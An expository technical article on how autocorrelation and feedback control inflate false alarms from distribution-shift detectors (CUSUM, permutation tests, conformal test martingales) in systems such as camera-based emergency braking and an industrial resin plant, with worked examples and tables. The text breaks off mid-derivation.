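# False alarms from distribution-shift tests on autocorrelated data from feedback-controlled systems

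## What a shift alarm promises and where it assumes independence

A shift alarm is a rule that monitors a stream of data and stops with a signal when the stream appears to have left its reference distribution, the distribution of the data on which engineers trained and tested the system. Factories first used such rules for quality control, and engineers now also apply them to neural networks in vehicles and other machines. Each rule has a proven limit on false alarms, but the proof usually assumes that the observations are independent, or at least that their order carries no information.

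Data from a system under feedback control are rarely independent. In this closed loop, the controller acts on measurements, and its actions affect later measurements. Successive measurements resemble each other, so an alarm designed for independent data can produce false alarms far more often than its stated rate.

One example is the automatic emergency braking system that Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) describe in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. They built it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A camera delivers 20 frames a second, and a neural network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead from each frame. A controller uses that distance and the car's speed to set the braking force. The car starts at 90 to 100 km/h, about 100 metres behind a stopped vehicle, and should stop between 1 and 3 metres short of it. One run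 (a complete episode, here one braking manoeuvre) took 140 frames, or 7 seconds. On test images the distance estimate was off by 0.56 metres on average, and Cai and Koutsoukos used this figure in choosing 1 metre as the closest acceptable stopping point.

That margin is a modest safety guarantee computed from recorded data. A more ambitious one might be that the car stops in time in at least 99 runs out of 100. Both hold only for data like the recordings, which contained at most light rain. When the simulated rain grew heavier during one run, the distance error rose to almost 11 metres and the car hit the vehicle in front. The rain affected only the picture, and the brakes and the road behaved as before.

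The guarantee assumes that the data still look like the recordings, and the alarm is there to check that assumption while the car is moving. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) argue in *Retrain or not retrain* that engineers should set up a similar check alongside trained predictors in general, to detect when the data have changed and retraining is due. In a car the response has to come sooner, for instance by switching to another controller or to a human. A false alarm therefore takes a working system out of service. Frequent false alarms also reduce people's trust in the alarm, as Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) note in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*.

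### False-alarm probability and average run length

Designers limit false alarms using two measures. The false-alarm probability is the probability that the alarm sounds within a stated horizon when nothing has changed. The horizon can be one run, an hour of driving or an unlimited future. The average run length is the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing changes.

At 20 frames a second, an average run length of 10,000 frames is 500 seconds, or 8.3 minutes. If false alarms arrive at a constant rate, the probability of at least one is about 1.4% during a single 7-second run, which may be tolerable, but 99.9% during an hour of driving. Reducing the hourly probability to 1% would require an average run length of about 7.2 million frames, or nearly 100 hours.

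The two limits exclude each other over an unlimited horizon, as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) explain in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*. An alarm that has some chance of staying silent forever has an infinite average run length, so an alarm with a finite average run length is certain to sound falsely eventually.

A long average run length can also still allow a high chance of an early false alarm. An alarm that sounds at the first frame half the time, and at frame 20,000 otherwise, has an average run length of just over 10,000. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove an additional limit for their own detectors: if the average run length is at least γ, the probability of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/γ. For a 140-frame run and γ = 10,000, this limit is again 1.4%, but it doesn't assume a constant rate.

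### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a running sum of deviations, reset at zero, that signals when it passes a threshold. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, set out the standard form. First reduce each frame to a number X, such as a measure of how unusual the image is. Let f₀ be the probability density of X under the recorded conditions and f₁ its density under the conditions the alarm should catch. The sum W starts at 0 and follows the rule

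Wₙ₊₁ = max(0, Wₙ + log[f₁(Xₙ₊₁)/f₀(Xₙ₊₁)]).

The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold b. The average increment is negative before the change, so W keeps dropping back to zero, and positive afterward, so W climbs. If the frames are independent, the average run length before a false alarm is at least eᵇ, which is about 10,000 frames for b = 9.21.

The plain CUSUM rule assumes independence when it adds up the increments. The evidence in a stretch of frames is the ratio of two joint densities, and a joint density equals the product of the single-frame densities only when the frames are independent. The logarithm turns that product into the sum. For dependent frames, each factor has to be the density of the frame given all the frames before it, f₀(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁). Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a generalised CUSUM that uses these conditional densities and for which the bound eᵇ still holds.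 Applying the plain rule to dependent frames counts much the same evidence repeatedly.

### A permutation test on a window

A window test compares the latest frames with the recordings and needs no densities. Take the scores of 1,000 recorded frames and of the latest 100 frames, which cover five seconds, and compute the difference between the two means. Then shuffle all 1,100 scores, treat the last 100 in the shuffled order as the window, and compute the difference again. After M shuffles, the p-value is

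p = (1 + number of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one) / (1 + M).

The alarm sounds when p is at or below a chosen level τ. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) proves that if the scores are exchangeable, the probability of a false alarm is at most τ, whatever the distribution of the scores. A sequence is exchangeable when it has the same joint distribution in every order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card affects the odds for the next.

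The test assumes exchangeability when it shuffles the frames. If the frames are exchangeable, the real difference is no more likely to stand out than any of the shuffled ones. But frames from five seconds of driving show the same road in the same light, and their mean can be well above or below the overall mean for that reason alone. A shuffled window mixes frames from many moments, so its mean varies less, and the real difference looks extreme by comparison.

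The limit τ applies to a single test, so repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm even when the data are independent. A car that tests every five seconds runs 720 tests an hour. To keep the hourly false-alarm probability to at most 1%, the designer can run each test at level 0.01/720. The smallest possible p-value with M shuffles is 1/(1 + M), so each test then needs at least 71,999 shuffles.

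### A conformal test martingale

This alarm accumulates evidence frame by frame and needs no fixed horizon. It works in four steps.

1. Give each frame a score that is large when the frame is unusual. One of the scores in Cai and Koutsoukos's car is the squared distance between a network's internal representation of the frame and a centre fixed from the training images.
2. Turn the score into a conformal p-value, the fraction of all scores so far, the new one included, that are at least as large as the new one. A random number settles ties. An unusual frame gets a small p-value.
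3. Bet against the p-value. Start with a running score M = 1 and multiply it at each frame by f(p), where f is a function whose average over p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 is 1. One choice is f(p) = 0.5/√p. It multiplies M by 5 when p = 0.01, leaves M alone when p = 0.25 and halves it when p = 1.
4. Sound the alarm when M reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm probability the designer accepts.

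The null hypothesis, the assumption under test, is that the frames are exchangeable. If it holds, M is a test martingale, a nonnegative running score that starts at 1 and whose expected next value equals its present value. By Ville's inequality, published by Jean Ville in 1939, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. Similarly, a gambler who starts a fair game with one coin and cannot go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100. A threshold of 100 therefore gives a false-alarm probability of at most 1%, however long the test runs.

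The proof in Angelopoulos and colleagues shows where the assumption comes in. With E for the expected value and a bar for "given", its central line reads

E[Mₜ | M₁, …, Mₜ₋₁] = Mₜ₋₁ · E[f(pₜ) | M₁, …, Mₜ₋₁] = Mₜ₋₁ · E[f(pₜ)] ≤ Mₜ₋₁.

The past drops out of the expectation at the second equals sign, which is valid only because the new p-value is independent of all the earlier ones when the data are exchangeable. The new p-value depends on where the latest score ranks among all the scores, while the earlier p-values depend on the order in which the earlier scores arrived, and exchangeability makes every such order equally likely. The step fails for camera frames. After a frame with p = 0.01, the next frame shows nearly the same scene and will probably also get a p-value near 0.01, so the expected multiplier is then closer to 5 than to 1.

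Another weakness of a plain martingale is that M shrinks when nothing changes. With the bet above it typically loses about 18% per frame, and after one uneventful run of 140 frames it stands near 2 × 10⁻¹². M must then recover from that loss before it can signal a later change. Vovk and colleagues therefore describe a CUSUM version, which tracks the largest ratio of the present M to any earlier M and signals when that ratio reaches c. Its average run length is at least c for exchangeable data. With c = 10,000, six frames in a row with p = 0.01 are enough to trigger an alarm, because 5⁶ = 15,625. Six independent frames would all score that low about once in 10¹² tries, but a car passing an odd object can produce six such frames in 0.3 seconds.

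Cai and Koutsoukos write that frames arriving one by one are correlated in time, so the martingale will keep growing even on unchanged data. They therefore computed it over a short sliding window, often of 10 frames, arguing that consecutive frames within so short a time differ mainly by noise and so count as exchangeable. Ten frames of the same road sign may well be exchangeable among themselves, but that is not enough, because the p-values compare them with calibration images from other moments, and all ten look equally strange against those. In one unchanged run, a speed-limit sign did push the martingales up until the car had passed it, though less in the version with the sliding window. The windowed alarm still raised only 0 to 2 false alarms in 108 unchanged runs, depending on the settings. However, those settings came from a search over thresholds, so the low count does not follow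 from Ville's inequality.

Their design also departs from the theory by comparing every new frame with the same 2,040 calibration images, instead of adding each frame to the comparison set as in step 2. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that p-values from a fixed set are dependent even if the frames are independent. If the calibration images happen to include too few unusual ones, every later p-value comes out slightly too small, and the multiplication compounds the error. Hennhöfer and colleagues include a similar warning with the fixed-calibration example in their software.

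### Marginal and conditional null

Autocorrelation is correlation between values of one series at different times. It rules out exchangeability in almost every practical case. If every ordering of the frames has the same joint distribution, then every pair of frames has the same correlation, so frames 1 and 2 must be as correlated as frames 1 and 1,000. In a real drive, the correlation fades as the gap between frames grows.

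This can happen even when nothing has changed. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) lists dependence over time and distribution shift as separate ways in which a series can fail to be exchangeable. An engineer who installs a shift alarm wants to detect the shift. Knowing which hypothesis the alarm tests helps to distinguish the two.

The marginal null is the hypothesis that each observation, taken alone, has the reference distribution or mean. The conditional null is the hypothesis that each observation, given everything before it, has the stated distribution or satisfies the stated bound. The marginal null can be true when the conditional null is false. *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) simulates a sequence of zeros and ones in which the first value is a fair coin toss, and a 1 follows a 1 with probability 0.9 and a 0 with probability 0.1.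 Each value taken alone is 1 with probability one half (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), so the marginal null of a fair coin is true, but the conditional null is false at every step after the first. Neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.8, values two steps apart have a correlation of 0.64, and the sequence is not exchangeable.

Under the marginal null, the car's image scores still have the distribution they had in the recordings, which is roughly what "nothing has changed" means. Plain CUSUM relies on a much stronger conditional null, under which the next score has that distribution whatever the last few frames showed. A conditional null implies independence if it specifies the same distribution at every step. But it can instead specify a distribution or bound that depends on the past, as the generalised CUSUM does, and alarms built on such a null can remain valid on dependent data.

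A test of exchangeability that rejects an autocorrelated stream is correct about exchangeability. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2021), in *Conformal testing*, deliberately design conformal test martingales to reject exchangeability when the data come from a Markov chain, a process like the coin above in which each value depends on the one before. But when the same test is used as a shift alarm, the rejection is a false alarm that sends an engineer to look for a change that did not occur. It is understandable to confuse a lack of exchangeability with a shift. *Betting on Moments* (2026) introduces exchangeability as the formal version of the idea that "the future looks like the past", and a stream with steady autocorrelation fits that idea without being exchangeable.

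In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in simulated forecasting data. Each score had exactly the right distribution, but neighbouring scores shared 95 of their 96 terms. A conformal test martingale with α = 0.05 raised a false alarm in 58 or 59 of 60 runs, compared with 2 or 3 when the scores were independent.

Recent work on conformal alarms has mostly aimed to make them faster. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the older methods' delay in detecting a real change can grow like √γ, where γ is the average run length. Their replacement starts a new martingale at every observation and combines them all. Its delay grows only like log γ, which they prove is the best possible to first order. For γ = 10,000 and a shift in the mean of 1.2 standard deviations, the leading term of the delay is about 13 observations. These results are the state of the art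 in 2026, but they apply to independent observations. On camera frames, the restarts could well cause more false alarms, because a short run of similar frames can then set off the alarm at any point in a drive, even late, when a single old martingale would have shrunk too far to react.

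## Working out how the control loop makes the data dependent

Successive measurements from a controlled system are correlated for several reasons. Some lie in the machine or its surroundings, and another is the controller, which engineers can change quickly with a software update. Designers of shift alarms have to distinguish these causes because they leave different patterns in the data and call for different remedies.

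### Inertia, overlapping scenes and slow conditions

Physical inertia is the simplest cause of dependence. A car at 100 km/h covers 1.4 metres between consecutive frames of a 20-frame-per-second camera. An obstacle 100 metres away in one frame is therefore about 98.6 metres away in the next, almost regardless of what the controller does.

Successive frames also show overlapping scenes, so a neural network that misjudges one frame will often misjudge the next in the same way. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle that its perception system sometimes failed to detect. Collisions became less common as the car detected the vehicle in more frames, but only until it detected the vehicle in about 75% of them. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more. Fourteen missed frames scattered over a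 140-frame run may do no harm, but 14 in a row leave the car unable to detect the vehicle for 0.7 seconds, in which it travels 19 metres at 100 km/h.

Weather, light and other slow conditions can last for a whole run. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that engineers usually train a perception model on shuffled images from many trips in varied weather, but a car will probably meet only one kind of weather on a single trip. Even an ordinary trip therefore looks unlike the training data as a whole. Slow conditions also make errors cluster. The safety argument in *The missing link* (2021) uses a formula to convert the single-frame error rate into the rate of dangerous error sequences, and that formula can change with conditions such as rain.

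A condition that barely changes during a run keeps the scores correlated throughout that run. Suppose each image score is the sum of two parts. One has variance 1.33 and a correlation that halves with every frame. The other is a lighting offset with variance 0.67, which is constant within a run but varies between runs. Scores from neighbouring frames then have a correlation of 0.67. The correlation falls to one third for frames 20 apart and stays there for frames further apart in the same run.

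*Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992) describes a General Electric plant that made polymer resin in batches. The viscosity of one batch was correlated with that of the next because workers could not empty a reactor completely between batches, the plant reused its solvents, and all the reactors drew on the same raw materials.

### How the controller changes spread and correlation

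A model with a single variable is enough to show what the controller contributes. Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Let x(t) be its deviation from the target at step t, for example a car's distance from the centre of its lane. Let u(t) be the control action, such as steering, and w(t) a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The plant follows

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t).

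Here a is the fraction of a deviation that would remain after one step without control, and b is the effect of one unit of control action. The disturbances are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Under proportional control the action is proportional to the deviation and opposes it, u(t) = −K x(t), where K is the gain. Substituting this into the first equation gives

x(t+1) = φ x(t) + w(t), with φ = a − bK.

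This is a first-order autoregression, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the last one plus new noise. If φ lies between −1 and 1, the process reaches a steady state in which its variance V is the same at every step. Then V = φ²V + 1, so V = 1/(1 − φ²). The correlation between values k steps apart is φᵏ. For a = 0.95, different gains give the following results.

| bK | φ | Variance of x | Correlation after 1 step | Correlation after 10 steps |
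|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no control) | 0.95 | 10.26 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 5.26 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.45 | −0.5 | 1.33 | −0.5 | 0.001 |

Feedback can reduce dependence as well as add to it. In this plant, it weakens the correlation that inertia would cause, and removes that correlation entirely at bK = 0.95. A higher gain overcorrects, so a deviation to the left tends to follow one to the right. With normally distributed disturbances, the gains 0.45 and 1.45 produce the same histogram of x, so a histogram of the reference data cannot show how dependent they are.

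The delay between a controller's action and its effect on the output limits how much correlation the controller can remove. Harris and Seppala explain this in *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques* by writing the output as a weighted sum of past shocks. Feedback can change only the weights of shocks at least as old as the delay. If an action takes five steps to affect the output, even the controller with the smallest possible output variance generally leaves some correlation between values up to four steps apart, but none between values further apart.

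Suppose engineers retune the controller from bK = 0.45 to bK = 0.05. The variance of x rises from 1.33 to 5.26 and its autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the wind is the same. If the alarm limits were set at three standard deviations under the old gain, ±3.46, then 0.27% of normally distributed readings fell outside them before the change, and 13% do after it. The disturbance w(t), which is the part of the next state that a correct model of the plant cannot predict, has the same distribution under every gain.

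An alarm after such a retuning correctly indicates that the distribution of x has changed, although the environment has not. The alarm may be useful, because the old safety guarantee also concerned data from the old controller. The calibration results in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026) likewise hold for the distribution under a particular operating regime, and a new controller can change that distribution. But an engineer who takes the alarm as a sign of bad weather will misdiagnose the cause.

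### How feedback hides a real shift

The controller can also hide a change in the environment. Suppose b = 1 and a steady side wind adds d = 1 to x at every step. Under proportional control the mean deviation m satisfies m = φm + d, so it settles at d/(1 − φ). This is 20 without control, 10 at φ = 0.9 and 2 at φ = 0.5. Control also reduces the standard deviation of x, but by a smaller factor, so the shift measured in standard deviations still falls, from 6.2 without control to 4.4 at φ = 0.9 and 1.7 at φ = 0.5.

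Integral control removes the rest. It adds a term proportional to the sum of all earlier deviations, for example

u(t) = −0.45 x(t) − 0.06 [x(0) + x(1) + … + x(t−1)].

As long as the mean deviation is positive, the sum keeps growing and the correction gets stronger. The action can only settle once the mean deviation is zero, and it must then cancel the wind exactly, so its mean is −1. In this example, the mean deviation t steps after the wind starts is 10(0.8ᵗ − 0.7ᵗ). It peaks at 1.7 after four steps, then falls to 0.8 after ten and 0.1 after 20. At 20 steps a second, the wind noticeably shifts the output for about one second. A test on the mean of the first 100 readings after the change would have a shift of 0.17 to detect, compared with 1.98 under proportional control alone. The control action, however, stays shifted for as long as the wind blows.

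Tsung (2001) gives the general argument in *A Note on Statistical Monitoring of Engineering Controlled Processes* and warns that a chart of the output has only a limited "window of opportunity" to detect a shift. An alarm still matters after the output returns to target because, as Tsung notes, control can hide defects and drifts until they lead to a catastrophic failure. A controller that is already compensating for a large disturbance also has less capacity left to correct the next one.

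Vander Wiel and colleagues had this problem at the resin plant. They wanted to keep viscosity near a target by adjusting the amount of catalyst in each batch. They modelled the disturbance D, the deviation in viscosity that would occur without adjustments, as

D(t) = ρ D(t−1) + e(t) − θ e(t−1),

where e is a series of independent shocks, and they estimated ρ = 0.8 and θ = 0.22. Their controller forecast D for the next batch and chose the catalyst to cancel the forecast. According to the model, this leaves only the independent shock e in the output, so a standard CUSUM would keep its stated false-alarm rate. It also hides most of any lasting shift. The first batch after a shift shows all of it, the second 42%, the third 29%, and later batches about 26%, which is (1 − ρ)/(1 − θ).

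Many control engineers would have added an integral term to remove the remaining 26%. Vander Wiel and colleagues decided against it, mainly because they wanted to detect shifts and remove the causes, but also because the term increases variation when no shift occurs. In the side-wind example, too, it raises the variance of x from 1.33 to 1.49. Even without the integral term, their CUSUM had limited sensitivity. They set it to quickly detect a shift of 2.8 units in the output, about one standard deviation, but the underlying process has to change by 10.9 units to produce a lasting shift of that size. Plant staff nevertheless used the chart to find a faulty catalyst valve and a problem with heat transfer.

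### Charting outputs or control actions

The control action still shows a shift, so an obvious remedy is to monitor the action instead of the output. Tsung compared the two in simulations with the same kind of disturbance and controller as at the resin plant. Tsung monitored each with a Shewhart chart, which signals when a single value falls outside fixed limits. The limits gave each chart an average run length of about 370 when nothing changed. Tsung then added a shift of two standard deviations of the disturbance. The table gives the average number of observations until the alarm, over 10,000 simulations, and the share of the shift that eventually remains in the output, calculated from the formula above.

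| ρ | θ | Share of shift left in output | Output chart | Control-action chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 40% | 40.9 | 7.6 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | 13% | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| −0.8 | 0.5 | 360% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| −0.8 | −0.5 | 120% | 2.9 | 56.2 |

Neither chart is always better. The control-action chart was more than five times as fast as the output chart when ρ = 0.8 and θ = 0.5, but about 19 times slower when both parameters were negative. With ρ = 0.8 and θ = −0.5, the output chart has the shorter average delay although only 13% of the shift remains. This average is misleading because the full shift appears in the first observation, and for normally distributed data the chart detects it immediately about 96% of the time. When it doesn't, detection takes roughly another 90 observations on average. In the only example Tsung plots, the output chart had not signalled after 50 observations.

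Vander Wiel and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the control rule can reconstruct the outputs from the actions and, for practical purposes, the actions from the outputs. The two series can therefore contain practically the same information, but their Shewhart charts differ because each point reflects only one value. Under pure integral control, the action is proportional to the sum of all past deviations, so a chart of the action resembles a CUSUM of the output. If an operator can override the controller, or an actuator reaches its limit, one series can no longer be reliably reconstructed from the other, so it makes sense to record both.

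Later studies mostly support this. Jiang and Tsui (2002) compared the two charts and found that a proportional-integral controller, the kind in the side-wind example, makes unexpected mean shifts difficult to detect in the output because it corrects them so well. In *A mean-shift pattern study on integration of SPC and APC*, Tsung and Tsui (2003) found that the path of the mean after a shift indicates how quickly each chart will respond. A designer can therefore calculate this path before choosing a chart, as in the wind example, but this requires a model of the disturbance, and a good one may not exist for a camera-based system.

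Tsung therefore recommends watching both series, which raises the false-alarm rate unless the designer widens the limits. The simplest way to set them is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm probability between the two charts. It is somewhat conservative but does not require knowing the correlation between output and action. Hotelling's T² statistic uses that correlation to combine both series into one distance from their usual values, and can do worse if the estimate of the correlation is poor. Capaci, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2020) argue in *On monitoring industrial processes under feedback control* that separate charts may help engineers understand how a disturbance and the controller interact. The action is autocorrelated even when the output is not, so its limits need their own calibration.

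In a large plant, the effect of a disturbance may appear in several variables. In *Exploring the Use of Design of Experiments in Industrial Processes*, Capaci, Bergquist and colleagues (2017) studied a simulated chemical plant with 19 control loops. They warn that an experimenter who looks only at the controlled variables may conclude that a disturbance has no effect, when the controllers have moved its effect to one or more of the variables they adjust, such as valve positions.

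### Perception errors depend on the states the controller visits

In the examples so far, the sensor measures x correctly. When a neural network does the sensing, its errors depend on the scene. *PEM* (2023), which describes a way to model perception errors in simulated tests of self-driving cars, lists as factors an object's distance, position, size and material, and whether other objects hide it. The controller influences several of these because it determines how close the car gets to the object and from which side.

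In the lane-keeping example, suppose the network fails on 1% of frames when the car is within 2 units of the lane's centre and on 10% when it is further out. With normally distributed disturbances and φ = 0.5, the car is further out 8% of the time and the average failure rate is 1.7%. With the same network, camera and road but φ = 0.9, the car is further out 38% of the time and the failure rate is 4.4%. The failures also come in longer sequences at φ = 0.9, because the car takes longer to return to the centre.

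Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) demonstrated a related problem in *Perceive With Confidence*. A network draws boxes around the chairs in a room, and a robot plans its path around the boxes. To make up for the network's errors, the method enlarges every box by a margin calculated from rooms where the chairs' true positions are known. But the larger boxes change the robot's path, so it sees the chairs from different angles and the network makes different errors. Dixit and colleagues call this closed-loop distribution shift.

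They compared two ways to set the margin in 100 new simulated rooms. With a margin based on the error rate averaged over rooms and robot positions, the robot missed obstacles more often than the stated limit, whatever limit they tried. A margin based on the worst position in each room kept misses within the limit because it does not depend on the robot's path. A whole trial counted as a failure if the robot mistook an obstacle for free space at any moment. This measure is somewhat strict for the averaged margin, but it is the relevant one because a robot needs to avoid obstacles throughout a trial. The robot completed slightly fewer tasks with the worst-position margin.

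The same effect occurs whenever engineers collect data with one controller and deploy another. Sinha and colleagues describe a delivery drone that gathers its training data while flying slowly and cautiously. If it then flies aggressively, its models of how others react to it can become dangerously inaccurate. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) shows that letting a trained network control a system can shift the distribution of states away from the one it was trained on. A shift alarm calibrated on the old controller's data will then tend to go off from the first day of deployment.

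### Diagnosing dependence in the reference data

Engineers can look for all of these effects before they design an alarm. They need complete runs with a record of the control actions and the controller version, and with the frames in their original order, because shuffled images can't be used to find these effects.

Start with the autocorrelation within runs. In a braking run the scores change steadily as the obstacle gets closer, and this trend can look like correlation. To remove it, subtract from each score the average score at the same frame number across all runs. Call the result s(t) and calculate

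r(k) = Σ s(t) s(t+k) / Σ s(t)²

for each gap k, averaging the products in the numerator and the squares in the denominator over all runs. Never pair the end of one run with the start of the next. For independent scores, r(k) from a single run of 140 frames would lie within about ±0.17 of zero 95% of the time. With 100 runs, the range narrows to about ±0.017. Harris and Seppala apply this kind of check to routine operating data, so it requires no special experiment. They also mention the portmanteau test, which combines the correlations at many gaps into one statistic. The control actions deserve the same check.

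If r(k) from the same calculation levels off above zero, the scores vary between runs. A first-order autoregression with φ = 0.9 has a correlation of only 0.00003 after 100 frames. If scores 100 frames apart still have a correlation of 0.3, something that lasts for the whole run probably accounts for about 30% of the variance. Grouping the runs by weather, time of day and route can help identify it. This step needs many runs, because 20,000 frames from five drives contain only about five samples of the weather.

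Data from one controller are enough to estimate φ, but not to separate the controller's contribution from the plant's inertia. A φ of 0.5 could come from a sluggish plant with firm control (a = 0.95, bK = 0.45) or from a plant with a = 0.5 and no control at all. Regressing x(t+1) on x(t) and u(t) does not help, because u(t) is an exact multiple of x(t). Lippi describes a related difficulty with learned models. Feedback makes the control actions depend on past unmeasured disturbances, and a network can fit the effect of those disturbances as if it were the plant's behaviour.

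In the simple model, data from a second controller version make it possible to solve for a and b separately. If K = 0.05 gives φ = 0.9 and K = 0.45 gives φ = 0.5, then substituting each pair into φ = a − bK gives two equations, whose solution is b = 1 and a = 0.95. For a real vehicle, engineers can run both versions on the same routes in similar weather, or in a simulator with identical disturbances, and compare the mean, spread and autocorrelation of the scores.

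They should also compare the perception errors of the two versions at the same distance, speed and visibility. If these errors match but the overall average has moved, the new controller is taking the system into different states, and the alarm needs reference data collected with that controller. If the errors differ, the camera, the network or the surroundings have probably changed as well.

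## Estimating how many extra false alarms dependence causes

An engineer who has measured the autocorrelation of a system's scores can estimate how often an alarm built for independent data will sound when nothing has changed. The estimate takes one line of algebra for a single test of a mean. A CUSUM requires an approximation, which fails when the correlation is strong. For a test martingale, a small matrix is enough to show how dependence weakens its control of false alarms.

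### One test of a mean

Take n consecutive scores with mean μ, variance σ² and correlation ρ(k) between scores k frames apart. The variance of their average is the sum of all the covariances between pairs, divided by n². Each score paired with itself contributes σ², and there are 2(n − k) ordered pairs with a gap of k, so

Var(average) = (σ²/n) · [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρ(k)],

where the sum runs over the gaps from 1 to n − 1. For independent scores the bracket equals 1. For the first-order autoregression of the lane-keeping example, ρ(k) = φᵏ. If the window is much longer than the correlation lasts, k/n is negligible wherever φᵏ is not, and the sum becomes φ + φ² + φ³ + … = φ/(1 − φ). The bracket is then

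D = 1 + 2φ/(1 − φ) = (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

D is the variance factor. The average of n such scores has the same variance as the average of n/D independent ones, so n/D is called the effective sample size. σ²D is the long-run variance V, which is the sum of the autocovariances at all lags (negative, zero and positive).

Suppose an alarm sounds when the average score of n = 100 frames is more than 1.96 σ/√n from μ. For independent, normally distributed scores, this happens 5% of the time. With autocorrelation, the actual standard deviation of the average is √D times what the test assumes, so the alarm limit is 1.96/√D actual standard deviations from μ.

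| φ | Variance factor D | Effective sample size of 100 frames | Real false-alarm probability of a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 300 | 0.07% |
| −0.2 | 0.67 | 150 | 1.6% |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 82 | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 33 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 5.3 | 65% |

The lane-keeping gains bK = 0.45 and bK = 1.45 produce identical histograms, but the false-alarm probability is 26% with the first gain (φ = 0.5) and 0.07% with the second (φ = −0.5).

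Negative autocorrelation makes false alarms rarer because neighbouring deviations cancel, but it also makes the limits wider than necessary. At φ = −0.5, the 100-frame test detects a shift of 0.15 standard deviations about 21% of the time. Setting the limits for the real variance would raise this to about 73% while keeping the false-alarm probability at 5%.

The long-window formula overstates the false-alarm probability for short windows. At φ = 0.9, the exact value of the bracketed term is 17.2 for 100 frames and 7.3 for 10 frames, giving false-alarm probabilities of 64% and 47%, respectively.

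A faster camera does not reduce the false alarms that dependence causes. *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) explains that observations become correlated when sensors sample faster than the system absorbs a disturbance, and that modern sensors can sample almost arbitrarily fast. If φ = 0.9 at 20 frames a second, then at 40 frames a second φ is √0.9, or 0.949, and D doubles to 38. Five seconds of driving yield 200 frames instead of 100, but the effective sample size is still 5.3. A designer who treats the 200 frames as independent gets a false-alarm probability of 75% instead of 65%.

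Conditions that last a whole run cause even more false alarms. In the earlier example of an image score with a constant lighting offset, averaging 100 frames reduces the variance of the changing part from 1.33 to 0.04 but leaves the offset's variance at 0.67. The variance of the average is therefore 35 times what the test assumes, and the 5% test raises a false alarm in 74% of unchanged runs. The effective sample size within one run never exceeds 3 (the total variance of 2 divided by 0.67), however long the window is.

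D is hard to estimate precisely from data. With 1,000 consecutive frames and a true φ of 0.9, the estimate of φ has a standard error of about 0.014, so D could plausibly be anything from 15 to 26. Engineers who don't trust the autoregression can add up the measured correlations r(k) instead, but they have to stop at some gap, because for a single series with its own mean subtracted, the r(k) for all gaps always add up to exactly −1/2, which would make D zero.

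### Why shuffling gives the wrong threshold

The permutation test can get the variance wrong even though it takes its threshold from the data, because shuffled windows vary less than real ones. The variance factor measures how much less.

Suppose the latest 100 frames and the 1,000 recorded ones are both stretches of consecutive frames with φ = 0.9. After shuffling, neighbours are nearly uncorrelated, and the difference between the two means has a variance of about σ²(1/100 + 1/1000) = 0.011 σ². In the original order, the variance is about 0.191 σ², which is 17 times as large. A two-sided permutation test at the 5% level therefore raises a false alarm about 64% of the time, the same as the simple test. More shuffles don't lower this rate, because they only estimate the wrong distribution more precisely. A valid resampling scheme has to preserve the dependence, as the wild bootstrap does by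 multiplying the ordered data by slowly varying random weights.

Autocorrelation raises the false-alarm probability by a larger factor at the strict levels that repeated testing requires, such as 1 in 72,000 for the car that runs 720 tests an hour. At the 5% level, φ = 0.5 raised it only fivefold. For roughly normal scores, the 1-in-72,000 level puts the limit at 4.3 times the assumed standard deviation. With the same autocorrelation, that is only 2.5 times the actual standard deviation, so the test gives a false alarm 1.2% of the time, more than 800 times as often as it should. The expected number of false alarms rises from 0.01 to about 8 an hour.

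### How much sooner a CUSUM sounds

For detecting a rise in the mean, engineers usually write the CUSUM as

S(t+1) = max(0, S(t) + x(t+1) − k),

with scores x scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and signal when S reaches h. The allowance k pulls the sum back toward zero between deviations. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5. For normal data this is the log-likelihood CUSUM for a shift of one standard deviation, with a threshold of b = 5.

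Its average run length has no simple exact formula, even for independent data, but a good approximation treats S as a continuous random path. The path drifts down by k per step, spreads with variance V per step, reflects at 0 and stops at h. If T(s) is the expected time to reach h from the level s, then

(V/2) T″(s) − k T′(s) = −1, with T′(0) = 0 and T(h) = 0.

The equation states that one step of time uses up one step of expected waiting. The first boundary condition describes the reflection at zero, and the second describes the stop at the threshold. Solving for T(0) gives

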